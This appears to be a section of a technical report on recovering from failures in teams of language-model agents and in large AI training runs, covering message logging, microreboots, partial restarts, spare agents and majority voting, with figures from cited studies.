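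In the previous section, a planner told a builder at 10:04 to use steel, crashed at 10:06 and went back to its 10:00 state. The builder had to go back too, because the planner might choose aluminium the second time. But if the planner chose steel because of a customer's message at 10:02, and the harness logged that message, the harness can deliver it again after the restart. If the planner always reacts to the same message the same way, it will choose steel again and resend the instruction. The builder recognises the duplicate by its number, ignores it and carries on.

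This method relies on what Elnozahy and colleagues call the piecewise deterministic assumption. Between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, a process always does the same thing if it starts from the same state. The harness therefore needs to log only these events, in enough detail to reproduce each one. Replay fails if the log omits a kind of event that affects the process. For example, a log of messages alone can't reproduce a process that also reacts to hardware interrupts.

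If the harness loses the customer's message, the builder becomes an orphan, a process whose state depends on an event that nobody can reproduce. It has to roll back although it never crashed. The three main kinds of logging handle this risk differently:

| Kind of logging | When the system records an event | Who rolls back after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Before the event can affect other processes | Only the crashed process |
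| Optimistic | Later, while the work continues | The crashed process and any orphans |
| Causal | Each message carries copies of the unsaved records it depends on | Only the crashed process |

Pessimistic logging makes partial restart simplest, but the process has to pause while the system saves each record. Senders can reduce the delay by keeping copies of their messages in their own memory, although the basic version of this method survives only one crash at a time. Causal logging avoids most of the pauses but makes recovery more complicated. To survive two simultaneous crashes, it must keep each record on three machines. When Elnozahy and colleagues wrote their survey, every commercial system with message logging used the pessimistic kind.

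### Microreboots

In *Recursive restartability* (2001), Candea and Fox proposed building software that tolerates restarts at several levels, from one component up to the whole system. A restart fixes many software failures even when nobody knows the cause, and a small restart takes little time to try.

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot* (2004), tested the idea on an auction website modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated users. They introduced three faults ten minutes apart. In one run, the recovery software restarted the whole server process after each fault. In the other, it restarted only the affected component, or a group of five components that depended on each other:

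| | Whole process | Affected components |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recovery time | 19.1 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
| Average failed requests per fault | 3,917 | 78 |

During a full restart the site served nobody, but while only the component that registers new users was restarting, other users could still browse, search and bid.

The site recovered this well because the researchers had rebuilt it to do so. Its components were small, so they started quickly, and they kept no important data of their own. A database held the accounts and bids, and a separate store held the users' sessions. No component could directly access another's internal data.

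Any request that reached a restarting component could get an instruction to retry after two seconds. Retrying is safe only if the request is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up an item is idempotent, but placing an order usually isn't. The design also calls for leases, which are time limits on locks, memory and other resources, so that a crashed component can't hold them forever.

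These precautions slowed responses modestly. Moving the session store to separate machines raised the average response time from about 16 to 28 milliseconds.

Less disruptive restarts also make false alarms less harmful. A full restart caused as many failed requests as 50 microreboots, so the site could make 49 unnecessary microreboots for each necessary one without causing more failed requests than a single full restart. That would help the example team, where about 15 out of 16 alarms would be false even with the best detector in the earlier comparison.

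A microreboot can't fix every failure. If a component crashes halfway through a change to shared data, other components may use the inconsistent result, whereas a full restart would clear that data from memory. Other faults are below the components, in the server process or operating system. The recovery software therefore started with the smallest restart and tried larger ones if the fault persisted. If restarting the machine didn't help, it alerted a person.

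An auction site is a favourable case because users' requests are short and mostly independent. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) examines a more tightly coupled system, a satellite ground station. The station had five main software components and was unavailable whenever any of them was down. The researchers killed each component 100 times and measured the time to detect the failure and recover. Recovery took 24.75 seconds with a full restart. Restarting only the failed component cut that to between 5.6 and 20.9 seconds, depending on the component.

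The slowest component to restart was also the least reliable. By the operators' rough estimates, the software that controlled the radio failed every ten minutes, three other components failed every five hours, and the fifth failed once a month. Weighted by those rates, the average recovery time with partial restarts is 19.8 seconds, only 20% less than with full restarts. When every component is necessary, a partial restart saves time only if the failed component restarts faster than the whole system. Candea and colleagues recommend considering failure rates and recovery times when dividing a system into components.

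### Why language-model agents are harder to replay

Message logging assumes that a restarted agent will make the same choices when it receives the same messages, but this doesn't hold for language-model agents. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that a restarted agent gets new output from its model, so it may choose differently. It may also repeat actions that have already affected the outside world.

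They propose logging every model reply and tool result as well. During replay, the harness returns the logged replies instead of asking the model again, so the agent makes the same choices up to the crash. How much the harness can recover still depends on where the state is:

| Location of the state | Examples | Recovery after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Conversation, unfinished files | Snapshots restore the files, but the model has to redo any reasoning that nobody logged |
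| The orchestrator | Plan, task list | The orchestrator restores them from its own log |
| Outside systems | Databases, web services | Some can return to an earlier version, while others need a correcting action such as a refund |

Suppose a coding agent compares several ways to fix a login page, chooses one, and crashes before writing any code. The shared files are intact, but the agent's decision is lost unless the harness logged it. Mraz and colleagues suggest that the harness could also give a new agent a record of what the failed agent read and changed, and let the new agent work out how to finish.

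The harness also has to determine which teammates can safely continue. Mraz and colleagues call everything that a task reads or writes its footprint. Agents can continue if their footprints don't depend on the failed agent's, but a plan may not list every dependency. Their main example is a change to Django, a framework for building websites. One agent deletes an attribute from a shared component while another agent's code still uses it, and the problem goes undetected until the final tests.

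The results are averages over five runs of this job per arrangement. Agents that worked in parallel and followed only the planned order of tasks finished about 40% sooner than agents working one at a time, but their code was faulty. The planner then used the failed attempt to add the missing dependencies. With the new plan, the agents produced correct code and were still 1.23 times as fast as agents working one at a time. None of these experiments included a crash, so the recovery method is untested.

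### How much state an agent needs back

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured what happens when a crashed agent recovers only part of its state. They chose 50 command-line tasks that an agent could solve and crashed it once during each, at a random point. In one version of the test, the model's replies came from a recording, while in the other a live model answered. These are the shares of tasks that the agent still solved:

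| What the agent got back | Recorded replies | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing, so it started again | 100% | 100% |

Restoring an agent's files and conversation is often not enough because the agent may also depend on programs that were running when it crashed. The live model sometimes repaired the damage, but its attempts to replace what was missing could also take it further from the original run. Starting again always worked, but the median task took 1.55 times as long with the live model and 1.81 times as long with recorded replies.

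The Crab system saves an agent's files and running programs together. When 96 agents shared a machine, saving after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab therefore monitors what each turn changes and skips the save when nothing needs saving, which was the case in up to 87% of turns. After the other turns, it saves while the agent waits for its model, and withholds the model's reply until the save is complete.

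A restored agent's memory may still be older than its files. Suppose an agent writes "a" in a file, adds "b" and crashes. If the restored file contains "ab" but the agent remembers only the first step, it will add a second "b". Crab prevents this by saving the model's replies. When the agent repeats an old request, Crab returns the saved reply and brings the agent up to date without repeating the action.

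In the main test, Wu, Chang and colleagues ran 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks and crashed the agent once during each. Crab recovered every run correctly, and runs took at most 1.9% longer than they would have without a crash. But these runs used recorded replies, so they don't show how often a live model would go off course after a recovery. Each agent also worked alone, with no teammates whose states had to match its own.

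Simpler forms of partial restart are already in use. Inspect, a tool built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models, can resume a crashed test from its last checkpoint when the user retries it, provided the agent supports checkpoints. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's files and running programs within milliseconds.

### Recovering agents during training

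*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies partial restart to agents that are learning by trial and error. Each agent depends on a worker process that runs its model and on an isolated environment where it edits files and runs commands, and either can fail.

When a worker failed in the original set-up, the system took about 30 seconds to detect the failure and 38.5 seconds to rebuild the worker. Regenerating the interrupted replies took tens of seconds more. Belayer keeps a standby worker ready to take over within a second, which makes replacing a failed worker up to 42 times faster. If detection still took 30 seconds, the time to detect and replace the worker would fall from 68.5 to about 31 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for a missed heartbeat.

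When an agent's environment fails, the conventional method is to start the agent's attempt again. The median attempt lasted nearly eight minutes, and failures in 1% of actions made a round of attempts take 48.7% longer. Belayer saves the environment together with the matching conversation, usually while the model is generating a reply. It recovered from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the conventional method.

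One of the injected failures also shows how a crash can get into an agent's memory. The environment ran out of memory, and the error message reached the model as if it were an ordinary result. The model treated the error as a memory problem in the task and changed its next action, leaving the real bug unfixed. If the system had saved a checkpoint at that point, the checkpoint would have included this misinterpretation.

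### Choosing a checkpoint that is fit to use

Checkpoints contain mistakes often enough that restoring the newest one can be a poor default. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs described earlier.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version, and the later checkpoint B contains an experimental edit that has failed a check. If a tool call then fails, restoring B brings back the rejected edit, while starting over loses the approved work. The agent should resume from A, provided the approval still applies.

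The system also has to decide what the agent may do next. Rereading a file is usually harmless, but repeating a call that may already have changed a database is not. Zhang and Liu therefore require a permitted combination of checkpoint and action. If no combination is permitted, the system has to stop or ask for help, even if it has a good checkpoint.

The researchers tested this with four fixed cases and 20 paired ones, all involving files. A system could restore a forbidden checkpoint exactly, repair the file and finish the task, so neither the accuracy of the restoration nor the final result revealed the bad choice. The researchers supplied the rules about which checkpoints and actions were acceptable. In a real team, someone would have to write those rules, and work containing an error that no check detects could still be accepted.

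### Actions that cannot be undone

Replaying an agent is most dangerous when it has already sent a message or made a payment. The best protection is to make the action idempotent, for example with the request identifiers described earlier. Mraz and colleagues propose deriving the identifier from the task, so that it stays the same even if the agent's wording changes.

If the service doesn't recognise repeats, the team may need a compensating action, such as a refund for a duplicate payment. Compensation can't fully undo some actions, such as sending a message that someone has already read. Mraz and colleagues also want more services to accept provisional actions, which take effect only after the team confirms them. A harness could then cancel an unconfirmed order if the agent that placed it crashed.

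*ACRFence* (2026) describes a safeguard that sits between an agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After a restart, a language model compares each new call with the record. If only details such as the time have changed, the safeguard returns the original response instead of repeating the action. If the recipient is different, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a separate line of work. If the model misjudges a call, the safeguard could let through a duplicate payment or suppress a genuine one.

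In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues found that security decisions can also become invalid after a restart, even if the system restores the agent's checkpoint correctly. For example, the agent may still rely on a user's permission although the circumstances have changed. The researchers demonstrated harmful consequences in three of the five systems they tested. A cautious harness would repeat security checks after a restart and ask again for any permission that might no longer apply.

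### One agent restarts while nine continue

Suppose one agent in the example team of ten crashes eight minutes after its last checkpoint, and the harness detects the crash immediately. Restarting takes six minutes, as before. If the harness restarts the whole team, all ten agents also have to repeat eight minutes of work, so the job finishes 14 minutes late.

After a partial restart, the other nine agents keep their work, but the failed agent is still 14 minutes behind. If the next barrier needs all ten and the failed agent had no time to spare, the nine wait 14 minutes for it, and the job finishes no sooner than after a full restart. Even if the barrier is another hour of work away, the agent still arrives 14 minutes late.

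The length of the wait, if the result is above zero, is:

wait = restart time + catch-up time − slack

Slack here is how much earlier than necessary the failed agent would have reached the barrier. The catch-up time is eight minutes if the agent has to redo its work, but it could be much shorter if the harness has logged the model's replies and tool results. If replay takes one minute, the delays to the team are:

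| Slack | Full restart | Partial restart, work redone | Partial restart, work replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 14 minutes | None | None |

Even without slack or a log, the partial restart has some value because the nine healthy agents don't have to repeat a combined 72 agent-minutes of work. This saves the cost of the model calls and avoids the risk of repeating their payments or messages.

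With full restarts and a checkpoint every 15.5 minutes, the team took an average of 4.8 hours to finish the four-hour job. About 18 minutes of that was repeated work. Replaying that work eight times as fast would cut the average to about 4.5 hours, even if the team never had any slack.

These figures assume that the nine can use everything the failed agent sent them before the crash. If the log is incomplete and the restored agent makes a different choice, any teammate that acted on the first choice has to roll back too. A teammate may also have to stop before the next barrier if it needs a file that the failed agent left half-edited.

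In some tasks, the other nine agents can neither continue nor wait. If the ten agents are robots holding up a heavy beam, nine may be unable to support it for even one minute, and restarting the tenth takes six minutes, followed by one minute of replay.

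## Full and partial restarts measured in large AI training runs

A partial restart saves the example team little time if the next barrier needs all ten agents. In large AI training runs, thousands of processors wait for each other at such a barrier several times a minute, and traditionally one failure sends all of them back to the last checkpoint. Because idle processors are expensive, their owners have measured the cost of restarts more closely than anyone has for teams of agents, and have found ways to keep the healthy processors running after a failure.

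### One training step

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training improves them in small steps. Most of the processors are GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. In the largest runs, thousands of GPUs together hold one complete copy of the model, called a replica, and several replicas train side by side. Each step has three parts:

1. Each replica processes its own batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change.
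2. The replicas exchange their gradients and add them up.
3. Each replica uses the total to update its parameters, so all the replicas are identical again.

The exchange is a barrier, so if a GPU fails and its replica can't deliver a gradient, all the other replicas wait. After a timeout, traditional software stops every GPU, replaces the broken one, rebuilds the connections between them and loads the last checkpoint.

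*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A single slow GPU, called a straggler, could also hold back thousands of others and was hard to find because it still worked.

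Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If that figure held throughout the 54 days, Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant human intervention.

### Restarting one replica out of twelve

Full restarts worked well at 32,000 GPUs, where Meta achieved 95–97% effective training time. But *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarts take longer as the system grows. Setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At the larger size, a full restart took up to ten minutes, and the researchers expected a failure every 18 minutes. A ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

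Their alternative, fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid-shared data parallelism), rebuilds only the replica that contains the failed GPU. The other replicas exchange gradients without it.

The failure may interrupt an exchange when only some GPUs have the total. Each surviving replica therefore checks whether all its own GPUs have it. If they do, the replica updates its parameters and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step, which may leave it one step behind the others.

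A replica that has fallen behind catches up without running the steps it missed. Suppose one replica is at step 96 when the others are about to begin step 100. While they work on step 100, it copies their parameters from the end of step 99. It then joins the exchange with a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, and applies that total to the copied parameters. All the replicas start step 101 with identical parameters. The returning replica later resumes its own data where it left off, so the model doesn't skip any data.

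Salpekar and colleagues tested the system once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings. When they killed one replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes and then resumed at normal speed. When the lost replica returned, all the replicas stalled for roughly another 100 seconds.

The researchers give a total stall of about three minutes, compared with ten for a full restart, but the two stalls they measured add up to nearly five. They seem to assume they have fixed two problems that each added 45 seconds to the first stall, but they had not yet repeated the full-scale test with both fixes.

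With a three-minute stall, 11 of the 12 replicas work for the remaining seven minutes of a ten-minute repair. The effective training time is then:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

With the stalls as measured, it would be about 72%. The advantage also depends on how often GPUs fail, and 18 minutes between failures is pessimistic by the standards of Meta's earlier runs. The table applies the same calculation, with a three-minute stall, to the failure rates of those runs, assuming eight GPUs per server:

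| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures at 98,000 GPUs | Full restart | Restart of one replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues' estimate | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 3 run | 31 minutes | 68% | 88% |
| 32,000-GPU run | 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |

These figures probably understate the benefit of the partial restart, because the ten minutes for a full restart don't include the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. With the new system, the surviving replicas hold the latest parameters, so they repeat at most the interrupted step.

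Smaller replicas would reduce the loss further, since each failure would remove less of the system. But every replica needs enough memory for the whole model, so Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise.

Training with a missing replica also reduces the data used in some steps, which might harm the model. The researchers tested this on smaller models with 256 GPUs, removing up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated temporarily, more with three replicas missing than with one, but the models ended up no worse for the same amount of data. Making parameter updates smaller while replicas were missing smoothed out the fluctuations. Nobody has run this comparison at full scale, where a second training run would be extremely expensive.

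Faults that corrupted numbers without stopping a GPU were harder to deal with. In the 32,000-GPU run, 37 of the 678 unexpected interruptions involved invalid or silently corrupted numbers. Meta traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days.

### Comparing recovery methods under the same crashes

Researchers usually test a recovery method only on the kind of training system they designed it for. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, combined eight recovery methods with seven ways of dividing the work on eight GPUs. They applied the same three crash patterns throughout: one worker crashes, two crash at once, or three crash 30 seconds apart.

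The researchers first crashed one worker with no recovery method in place. Training stopped completely in six set-ups, and the remaining workers took about ten minutes to detect the crash because the software's default timeout was 600 seconds. When the researchers shortened the timeout to 30 seconds in one set-up, the remaining workers detected the crash after 30 seconds.

Two set-ups kept training after a worker crashed. In one, a central server waited up to five seconds for its seven workers and then used whatever gradients had arrived. Its speed fell by 13.7%, close to the one-seventh drop expected from losing one of seven workers. In the other, called gossip training, each worker exchanges parameters only with its neighbours. After the crash, the remaining workers processed about 18% more examples per second because the lost worker's neighbours had one fewer partner to wait for, but the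 model learned no faster.

Aljbab and Barrak then compared ways of saving the state of a small image-recognition model. These are the results for the set-up in which the GPUs pass gradients around a ring:

| Method | Extra running time | Time to restore the state | Average work lost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save to disk every 100 steps | 0.5% | 0.16 seconds | 50 steps |
| Copy to another worker's memory every 100 steps | 3.8% | 0.02 seconds | 50 steps |
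| Copy to two other workers' memory every 100 steps | 6.8% | 0.02 seconds | 50 steps |
| Copy to another worker's memory after every step | 372% | 0.02 seconds | Half a step |
| Save only after a warning | None | 0.9 seconds | Almost none |

Copying to memory every 100 steps restores the state 0.14 seconds sooner than saving to disk, but it slows training throughout. It would finish the job sooner only if crashes came less than about four seconds apart. Saving after a warning doesn't slow training until a save is needed, but it can't help when a crash comes without warning.

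The added running time also depends heavily on the set-up. In one set-up with about 2.6 gigabytes to save per GPU, copying to memory every 100 steps added 176% to the running time, because each copy took longer than the 100 steps. In another with slightly more to save, copying every 100 steps added only 14%, because each step was much slower.

The restore times in the table are mostly estimates based on how fast the data can move. In the set-ups that stopped, the timeout killed the surviving processes before they could load anything, and the test software had no way to form a new group. Aljbab and Barrak directly observed recovery or continued training in only ten of 133 workable combinations of set-up, method and crash pattern. After three crashes in succession, only gossip training kept going. The other teams could be stuck even with an intact copy of their state, because nothing reconnected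 the survivors.

### Computing the missing work elsewhere

Meta's system leaves a lost replica's data out of the current step. SPARe, from Lee and colleagues, has other processors compute the missing part, so every update is the same as it would have been without the failure.

SPARe divides the data for each step into shards, one for each group of GPUs. Each group normally computes only its own shard, but it also has a list of other groups' shards. If a group fails, another group with the missing shard on its list computes that shard as well as its own. The rest have to wait, so a step takes about twice as long after the first failure. Further failures add little time, because many other groups can compute a second shard during the same wait.

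A full restart is necessary only when every group that holds a particular shard has failed. Suppose there are N groups, each shard is on r of them, and k groups have failed at random. The chance that a given shard is lost is about (k/N)^r, so:

chance that no shard is lost ≈ exp(−N × (k/N)^r)

With 600 groups and eight copies of each shard, the chance of having lost a shard is only about 1% after a quarter of the groups have failed. On average, the system survives about 250 failures before it needs a full restart.

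Lee and colleagues simulated a system of 600,000 GPUs with a failure every five minutes on average and full restarts that took an hour. Meta's ten-minute restart would take roughly that long at this scale if restart time grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. The researchers compared SPARe with two baselines. The first used only checkpoints, and training hardly advanced because a restart took 12 times as long as the average gap between failures. The second combined checkpoints with ordinary replication, in which groups always compute every copy of their data.

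In a simulation with 600 groups, training took 2.5 times as long under SPARe as it would have without failures, compared with 4.3 times under the best version of ordinary replication. Across the three group sizes tested, SPARe reduced training time by 40–52% compared with replication, but training still took more than twice as long as it would have without failures. The simulation didn't include a system like Meta's that brings failed replicas back one at a time. Meta's approach gives up a twelfth of the computing power during a repair, which is much less than the extra computation needed to double the work in every step, if the model can tolerate steps with less data.

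### Keeping the state when only a process dies

Many failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a smaller study with 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%.

When a training process dies, its part of the model is normally lost from GPU memory. Leto has a separate process own that memory, so the latest parameters stay on the GPU. It also keeps a "shadow" process ready beside each training process, with its connections already set up. After a failure, the shadows replace all the training processes at once, including the healthy ones. This replaces every process, as a full restart does, but preserves nearly all the work.

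If the crash interrupts an update, some parameters have new values and others have old ones. Leto updates them in small blocks and records which blocks are complete, so the replacement can finish the update. Every ten steps, Kim and colleagues killed a process during an update and made some of its memory unreadable. Training still followed exactly the same course as a run without failures.

They compared Leto with several systems that keep checkpoints in memory, including Gemini, which is unrelated to Google's model of the same name. These are the results for a model with 49 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, with one process failure every ten minutes and the same checkpoint interval for each system:

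| System | Setting up | Repeating work | Total recovery | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 59 seconds | 68 seconds | 127 seconds | 74.1% |
| Gemini with a prepared spare | 35 seconds | 53 seconds | 88 seconds | 80.5% |
| Leto | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 19 seconds | 91.0% |

Across five models, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternative for each model. The advantage shrinks when hardware breaks, because Leto must then use an ordinary checkpoint. In a test with equal numbers of process and hardware failures, productive time was 91.2% with Leto and 86.6% with the improved version of Gemini. When every failure involved broken hardware, Leto did slightly worse than Gemini. *PHOENIX* (2026) handles hardware failures by swapping in a spare machine during the run, and restores training about 40 seconds after a failure.

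If only a network connection fails, the software may not need to restart anything. *R2CC* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) moves unfinished transfers to a backup connection and spreads later traffic over the working ones. With this method, disabling one of a server's eight network cards slowed training by less than 1.1%.

### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has fewer barriers. Several groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model for many steps before they compare results. For each parameter, the system then calculates the average change across all M learners:

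average change = (1/M) × sum of (old value − learner's new value)

It uses this average to update the shared model, and every learner continues from there. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into pieces and synchronises them at different times while training continues. Both methods greatly reduce the data that learners have to send, but they still need every learner to take part, so a lost learner can stop the rest at the next synchronisation.

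Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program called the syncer combines the updates it has received once a minimum number of learners have reported, which was one in most experiments. A missing learner gets a weight of zero, and the others keep training. If a learner returns after a short interruption, it receives the updates it missed. After a long interruption, it copies the current state from another learner.

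The researchers simulated up to 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average. At that rate, a group of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary training spent 27% of the available chip time on useful work, and a version that could continue with fewer chips after a short pause spent 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo reached 88% with eight learners and 93% with 16.

Eight learners on 1.2 million chips achieved 88%, the same as the version with pauses on 150,000 chips, because each failure interrupts only one learner, and each learner has an eighth of the chips and therefore an eighth of the failures.

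To see whether the missing updates harmed the model, Douillard and colleagues trained real models on far fewer chips and removed data to match the simulated failures. At the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, a five-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the version with pauses, and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 59.4. The largest model in the study had nine billion parameters, so the effect on the biggest current models is uncertain.

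Ignoring slow learners completely did cause harm. In another experiment, the slowest of eight learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added further random differences in speed:

| When the syncer combines updates | Useful chip time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight learners have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
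| After one has reported, plus a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait added no training time because it fit within the system's slack. The learners can train for two more steps before they need the combined update, so the slack is the time two steps take minus the time needed to collect and combine updates from the minimum number of learners. The syncer measures these times as it runs and waits for less than the slack.

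The syncer is a single point of failure, much like an orchestrator. It runs on ordinary processors, which the researchers expect to fail less often than the specialised chips. They simulated failures only in the chips, not in the syncer.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation by having the learners mix their parameters only approximately, so their copies of the model may differ slightly. This made training less sensitive to communication failures, and the models learned nearly as well as with DiLoCo in some tests and comparably in others.

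### Why these methods don't transfer directly to agents

Training workers are largely interchangeable. Any healthy GPU of the right type can replace a broken one after loading its state, and any group in SPARe can compute any shard whose data it has. In an agent team, the lost member may have been the only one with a certain skill, tool or password.

The replicas' results are also numbers that the system can add and average. If one of 12 gradients is missing, the total of the others is still a reasonable guide to how the model should change. But an application may be unusable without its login page, and a design in steel can't be usefully averaged with one in aluminium. An agent team also has no general equivalent of the zero gradient, which lets a returning replica take part in a step without having done any of the work.

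Repeating a training step changes only the contents of the machines' memory, so the software can discard a half-finished step and try again. An agent's actions can also have effects outside that memory, so an agent that repeats its last few minutes of work might pay an invoice twice.

Training steps also take a fairly predictable amount of time. Meta's steps took about 20 seconds, so a 60-second timeout left a wide margin. Language-model agents' response times vary much more.

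Finally, a training run can be paused, whereas the robots loading the goods lift had only ten seconds before the doors closed. A three-minute stall at Meta's scale wastes a great deal of computing time, but the parameters are still there when the GPUs resume.

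## Spare agents and takeover of a lost agent's role

During a partial restart, the team is one agent short until the failed agent returns. If a spare takes over the role, the others can carry on in the meantime, and a robot that is beyond repair doesn't have to return. This works only if the spare knows enough to do the job and hasn't failed for the same reason.

### Cold, warm and hot spares

A spare needs the lost agent's instructions, its latest state, the messages it hadn't answered and its access rights. Engineers distinguish three kinds of spare by how much is ready before the crash:

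| Kind | What is ready before the crash | What the harness still has to do | Cost while idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Only the software | Start the spare, load a checkpoint and catch up | Almost nothing |
| Warm | A running process with its tools and connections | Load a checkpoint and catch up | Memory or a reserved machine |
| Hot | An up-to-date copy of the agent's state | Transfer the access rights and let the spare act | Up to as much as a working agent |

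Suppose again that an agent crashes eight minutes after its last checkpoint and that starting an agent takes six minutes. A cold spare needs 14 minutes to catch up, or seven if it can replay the lost work in one minute. A cold spare is no faster than restarting the original agent, but it also works when the original machine is broken. A warm spare skips the six-minute start, so it needs eight minutes, or one minute with replay. A hot spare can take over within seconds of the harness noticing the crash, which may be the only option when the team has little slack.

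*Leto*'s shadow processes were warm spares, whereas *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes cold replacement in a fleet of 96 robots that collect training data. If a robot's control process crashes, its replacement receives nothing from it. The new process discards any action computed for the old one and begins a new attempt once the robot has been reset. In one run, a robot that lost contact with a sensor was out of service for 13 minutes, including an 11-minute restart. The other 95 robots continued because none of them needed it, but they would all have had to wait if the fleet had been synchronizing at a barrier.

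A hot spare for a language-model agent may decide differently from the agent it is copying if it calls its own model. The harness can instead give the spare the model replies the working agent received, which also saves model calls. The harness must also block the spare's actions until the takeover, or both agents may, for example, pay the same invoice.

### Ten out of twelve

Suppose the example team has two hot spares, and either one can take over any role immediately. The spares crash as often as the working agents, and nobody restarts a crashed agent. The team finishes its four-hour job if at least ten of the twelve survive. Each has a survival chance of p = exp(−0.2), or about 82%, so:

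chance of finishing = p¹² + 12p¹¹(1 − p) + 66p¹⁰(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that exactly twelve, eleven and ten agents survive. The factor 12 counts the ways to lose one agent, and 66 counts the ways to lose two. The terms come to 9.1%, 24.1% and 29.3%, for a total of about 62.5%, compared with 13.5% without spares.

Spares help much more if they can fill any role. With a dedicated spare for each of its ten roles, the team would have a 72% chance of finishing, compared with 80% with only three interchangeable spares. But a spare that can replace any agent has to keep up with the work of all ten, which may be more than one language model can usefully read.

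Spares help even more if the harness also restarts crashed agents. With two spares and six-minute restarts, the team stops only if three agents are down at once, so its chance of finishing without a stop is about 99.7%. Twelve agents working for four hours use 48 agent-hours. Ten agents with checkpoints and full restarts use about as many agent-hours on average, but take 4.8 hours to finish.

These figures assume that every takeover works. On average, two working agents crash during the job, so if one takeover in 20 fails and stops the team, the chance of finishing without a stop falls from 99.7% to about 90%. A team with several spares may therefore gain more from testing its takeover procedure than from adding another spare.

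### When an outage also disables the spares

Suppose now that all the agents and spares use one model service, and that there is a 10% chance of an outage that ends the job. The outage comes on top of the individual crashes and is independent of them. The team then needs both enough surviving agents and a working service, so each chance of finishing is multiplied by 0.9. Without restarts, the results are:

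| Hot spares | Individual crashes only | With a 10% chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 88.6% |

Adding more spares cannot raise the chance above 90%. Checkpoints stored elsewhere could save the work, but the team would still have to wait for the service to return.

Spreading the agents over several services helps only if enough of them survive an outage. With ten agents on one service and two spares on another, an outage of the first leaves only two agents. To survive the loss of either service, the team needs ten agents on each, or 20 in all. With three services it needs five on each, or 15 in all, and with six it needs two on each, which is the original 12.

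The six-service arrangement needs the fewest spare agents, but using more services also means more outages. If each service independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least ten agents keep their service is 99% with two services, 97% with three and 89% with six. Spreading twelve agents over six services would be slightly worse than keeping them all on one, which gives a 90% chance, even before counting crashes of individual agents.

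### Voting among copies

A spare doesn't help when an agent keeps running but gives a wrong answer, because nothing triggers the takeover. Voting can help in this case. Several agents do the same task, and the software accepts the answer most of them give. One spare is enough to replace one crashed agent, but outvoting one wrong agent takes three agents in total, because two that disagree leave no majority.

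Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested this on a system that looks up the official hazard warnings for chemicals. Three models each read the same saved page from the European Chemicals Agency, and the software kept every warning that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed warnings. The researchers ran nine substances ten times each, and excluded three Gemini calls that the service had failed to answer after three attempts:

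| | Failed runs | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of requests concern substances with two or more warnings, the only substances that caused failures. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions. They are probably too narrow, because ten runs on one substance provide less information than one run on each of ten substances.

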